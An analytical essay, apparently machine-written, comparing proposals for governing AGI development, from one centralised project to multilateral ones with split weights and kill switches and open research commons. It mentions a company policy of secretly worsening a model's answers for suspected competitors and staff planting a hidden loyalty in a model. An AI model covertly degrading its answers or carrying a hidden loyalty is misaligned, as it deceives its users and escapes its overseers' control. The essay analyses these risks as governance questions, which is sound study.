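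Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, but stress how unsure they are. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that nobody can control at under 10 per cent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates, and accept that a higher figure could change their conclusion. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

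Commenters on the paper objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One illustrated this with made-up figures in which a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, and the chance of success against each falls to 33 per cent. The chance of stealing at least one model is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. For three projects to be as safe as one, each project's risk would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

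This is a serious objection, because weights are a secret that can be copied. It depends on the three models being about equally good, and the commenter pointed out that the case for several projects depends on this too. If one project is far ahead, the others do little to limit its power, but if they are close, a thief can choose whichever is easiest to rob.

Davidson and Hadshar replied that several projects do not have to be as secure as one, only secure enough. They expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5, on RAND's security scale. The government may be able to do this, but two years later outside assessments put the leading companies at about level 3. Until their security improves, the objection is stronger than the reply.

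Another commenter doubted that a single project would attract more thieves, because a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it. The reply was that a government takeover of all AGI work would show China how much that government thought was at stake. If that is right, centralising would itself increase the number of attacks, as in the table above.

A commenter raised a further objection by applying Bostrom's urn to AI. Each project draws its own ball, so more projects mean more chances of building an AI that nobody can control. One of the two co-authors answered that one responsible project could also find a way to control such systems and show the others that it works. The commenter doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with their competitors.

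The same co-author later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. This fits the way leak risk grows as more projects hold a secret that can be copied. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is just under 10 per cent with two projects and 26.5 per cent with six. The second project already provides a rival that could expose the first.

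### Spreading nuclear plants among countries

One authority can also divide what it holds among several places. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, proposed this for nuclear technology in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946). A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies, run every plant that made bomb material and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run safer operations under licence, such as small research reactors whose fuel contained additives that made it hard to use in a bomb.

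The committee did not believe that inspectors could police national plants. It is much easier to notice a uranium mine that should not exist than to prove that a permitted mine is secretly supplying a weapons programme. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning. The committee also wanted to leave as much work as possible to countries and companies, so that security would not require too much central power.

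*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance between them. The Authority might have some guards, but they could not hold a plant against the host country's army. The real protection would come from other countries having similar plants on their own soil. A country that seized the plants within its borders would alert everyone else and then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

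This reasoning works for plutonium but not for a secret that can be copied. A country that seized one of five equal plutonium plants would get only a fifth of the total. If five countries each held a copy of a model's weights, though, any of them could seize the whole model and use it as soon as it had enough computers.

Supervision was the plan's weakest safeguard against internal abuse. The Authority was meant to know more about nuclear technology than anyone else, and would help decide which activities were dangerous enough for it to take over. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. Rival governments might have found it hard to tell whether the Authority had done wrong, let alone agree that it had.

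The authority would be most vulnerable to outside exploitation through its staff, whom it would recruit from many countries. They would learn secret methods, and some might take these home, as Khan later took Urenco's centrifuge designs. The United States would also have to share much of its knowledge. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that even theoretical information might save a rival a year or so, though it would still need many years to build the plants.

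Nobody has tried the plan. The Soviet Union rejected a revised American version, which would have admitted foreign inspectors and plant managers and limited the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The committee had expected the American lead to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, three years after that forecast.

### A multilateral AI project

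In *An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an AI project that several governments would own together. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites, and tries to solve the copying problem by splitting the weights. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project.

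The argument for including several governments is strongest if the first AGI can quickly build far more capable successors. Whoever controls it might then be able to disarm every army and run most of the economy, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests, and would in effect govern the world. If a government that controlled the project alone turned authoritarian, nobody could stop it, but other governments could still resist if they shared control.

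The project would store the weights in encrypted parts and give one part to each founding member. This is k-of-n control, since no government could use the model without parts held by others. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries could shut the data centres down with kill switches.

The voting rules restrain the United States less than the list of members suggests, because it would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whom the AI should obey, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. But a president could ignore a lost vote and seize the data centres on American soil, which is the weakest point on internal abuse. The kill switches are meant to prevent this, but MacAskill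 accepts that the United States might refuse to allow them. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Splitting the weights protects stored copies better than working ones. A data centre normally has to put all of a model's weights together to run it, so the weakest point against outside exploitation is the staff who could copy them there. With nine governments involved, a foreign intelligence service would also have more people to approach. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's paper raised the related problem that members of a global project could pass what they learned to secret projects at home. Splitting the weights would not prevent this.

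Countries left out of the project might try to steal the weights or attack the data centres. MacAskill would therefore give countries that kept to the rules a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. He tentatively prefers this plan to the other feasible ones, but has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because he now thinks AI progress may be less explosive. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that most of the work is unfinished and that its researchers do not currently plan to continue it.

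### Safeguards for a US government project

If the United States centralised AGI development alone, no other country could veto its decisions, and all the safeguards would have to come from its own institutions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes seven for this case, without arguing for or against such a project:

- rules for reporting dangerous capabilities, with protection for staff who disagree
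- procedures for pausing
- a board with binding powers
- separate teams for internal audit and for estimating risk
- an office to follow rivals' progress and plan for crises
- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

Any technician who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run, though more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Before each major step, such as using a new model inside the project, the technical team would have to show a board of civilian experts that the step was safe. The board would have powers granted by Congress and would need more than a simple majority to let the work continue. Unlike competing companies, a single project could stop at a danger threshold without fearing that a careless American rival would overtake it.

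These measures address accidents better than abuse. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave decisions about its strategic use to others, so a reliable model that helped a president to spy on opponents might pass every test. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the risks of concentrated power outside the paper's scope, but recommends planning for a coup by people within the project. Possible responses include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. However, the president commands the military, so military intervention would be of little use if the president was behind the coup.

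The main weakness on outside exploitation is that the seven features do not include protecting the weights. Hastings-Woodhouse urges the project to invest heavily in security, but the detailed proposal is for diplomacy after a theft, when the thief already has a copy. The pause procedure could also help an outsider who recruited a technician to sabotage the project. Requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour would limit the damage, and seems a reasonable condition for letting junior staff stop something dangerous.

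### Wider access

Some people want more organisations to be able to build and study advanced AI. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that even if AI becomes far more intelligent than people, this does not mean that only the government and a few companies should have access to it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader argument about power in his essay "Balance of Power". *Vitalik Urges Decentralization to Protect Freedom* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports his view that economies of scale now overpower the checks that once kept any one group from dominating.

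Buterin's remedy is to "mandate more diffusion", according to Cryptonewz's *Ethereum's Buterin reveals how to fight soulless centralization*. He gives the example of Lido, a service that holds about 24 per cent of the currency people have deposited to help run Ethereum. He argues that people fear Lido less than they would a single company of that size because many participants share control of it. How an authority divides control internally may therefore matter as well as the number of authorities.

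In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share powerful computers and models. He criticises an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that let the company secretly make a model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. He thinks the company's real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make. He also argues that safety depends on finding errors, and that more people could find them if they did not have to join one of a few secretive companies to do so.

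Having more independent experts would make internal abuse harder to hide, but Konwinski does not expect the commons to match the budgets of the largest companies. The proposal's weakest point on internal abuse is that members of the commons might be able to examine last year's models and still know little about the ones a chief executive was using in private.

Konwinski's commons is most vulnerable to outside exploitation because many institutions would hold copies of a model. If 50 institutions each had the weights of a dangerous model and a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 92 per cent. Publishing the weights would leave nothing to steal, but anyone could then misuse the model. Konwinski takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not want openness regardless of the risk. But he does not explain how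 a commons would keep a dangerous model away from someone who wanted to build a biological weapon.

According to Live Bitcoin News' *Ethereum's Vitalik Fears Government Power Over Big Tech*, Buterin rejects the idea that dangerous technology requires concentrated power, and expects defensive technology in many hands to provide security instead. Microsoft's fix for the EternalBlue flaw gives this some support, but it did not help the many WannaCry victims who had not installed it. There may also be no good defence to distribute against some weapons, such as the easily made nuclear weapons in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment.

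Davidson and Hadshar discuss a compromise that would widen access while keeping the most dangerous work in one place. A single project would do nothing but train the most powerful models and test their safety. In one version, more than five private companies would adapt the models and sell them to the public. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on political lobbying. This division resembles the line Acheson and Lilienthal drew between dangerous operations and those that countries could run under licence.

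Its weakest point on internal abuse is that the project's staff could build a hidden loyalty into a model before the companies received it, and every company might then pass it on. Its weak point on external exploitation depends on how the companies get access. If they receive the weights, thieves could steal the weights from any of them. If they adapt the models on the project's computers, the project can keep the only copy, but it can also cut off any company that displeases it.
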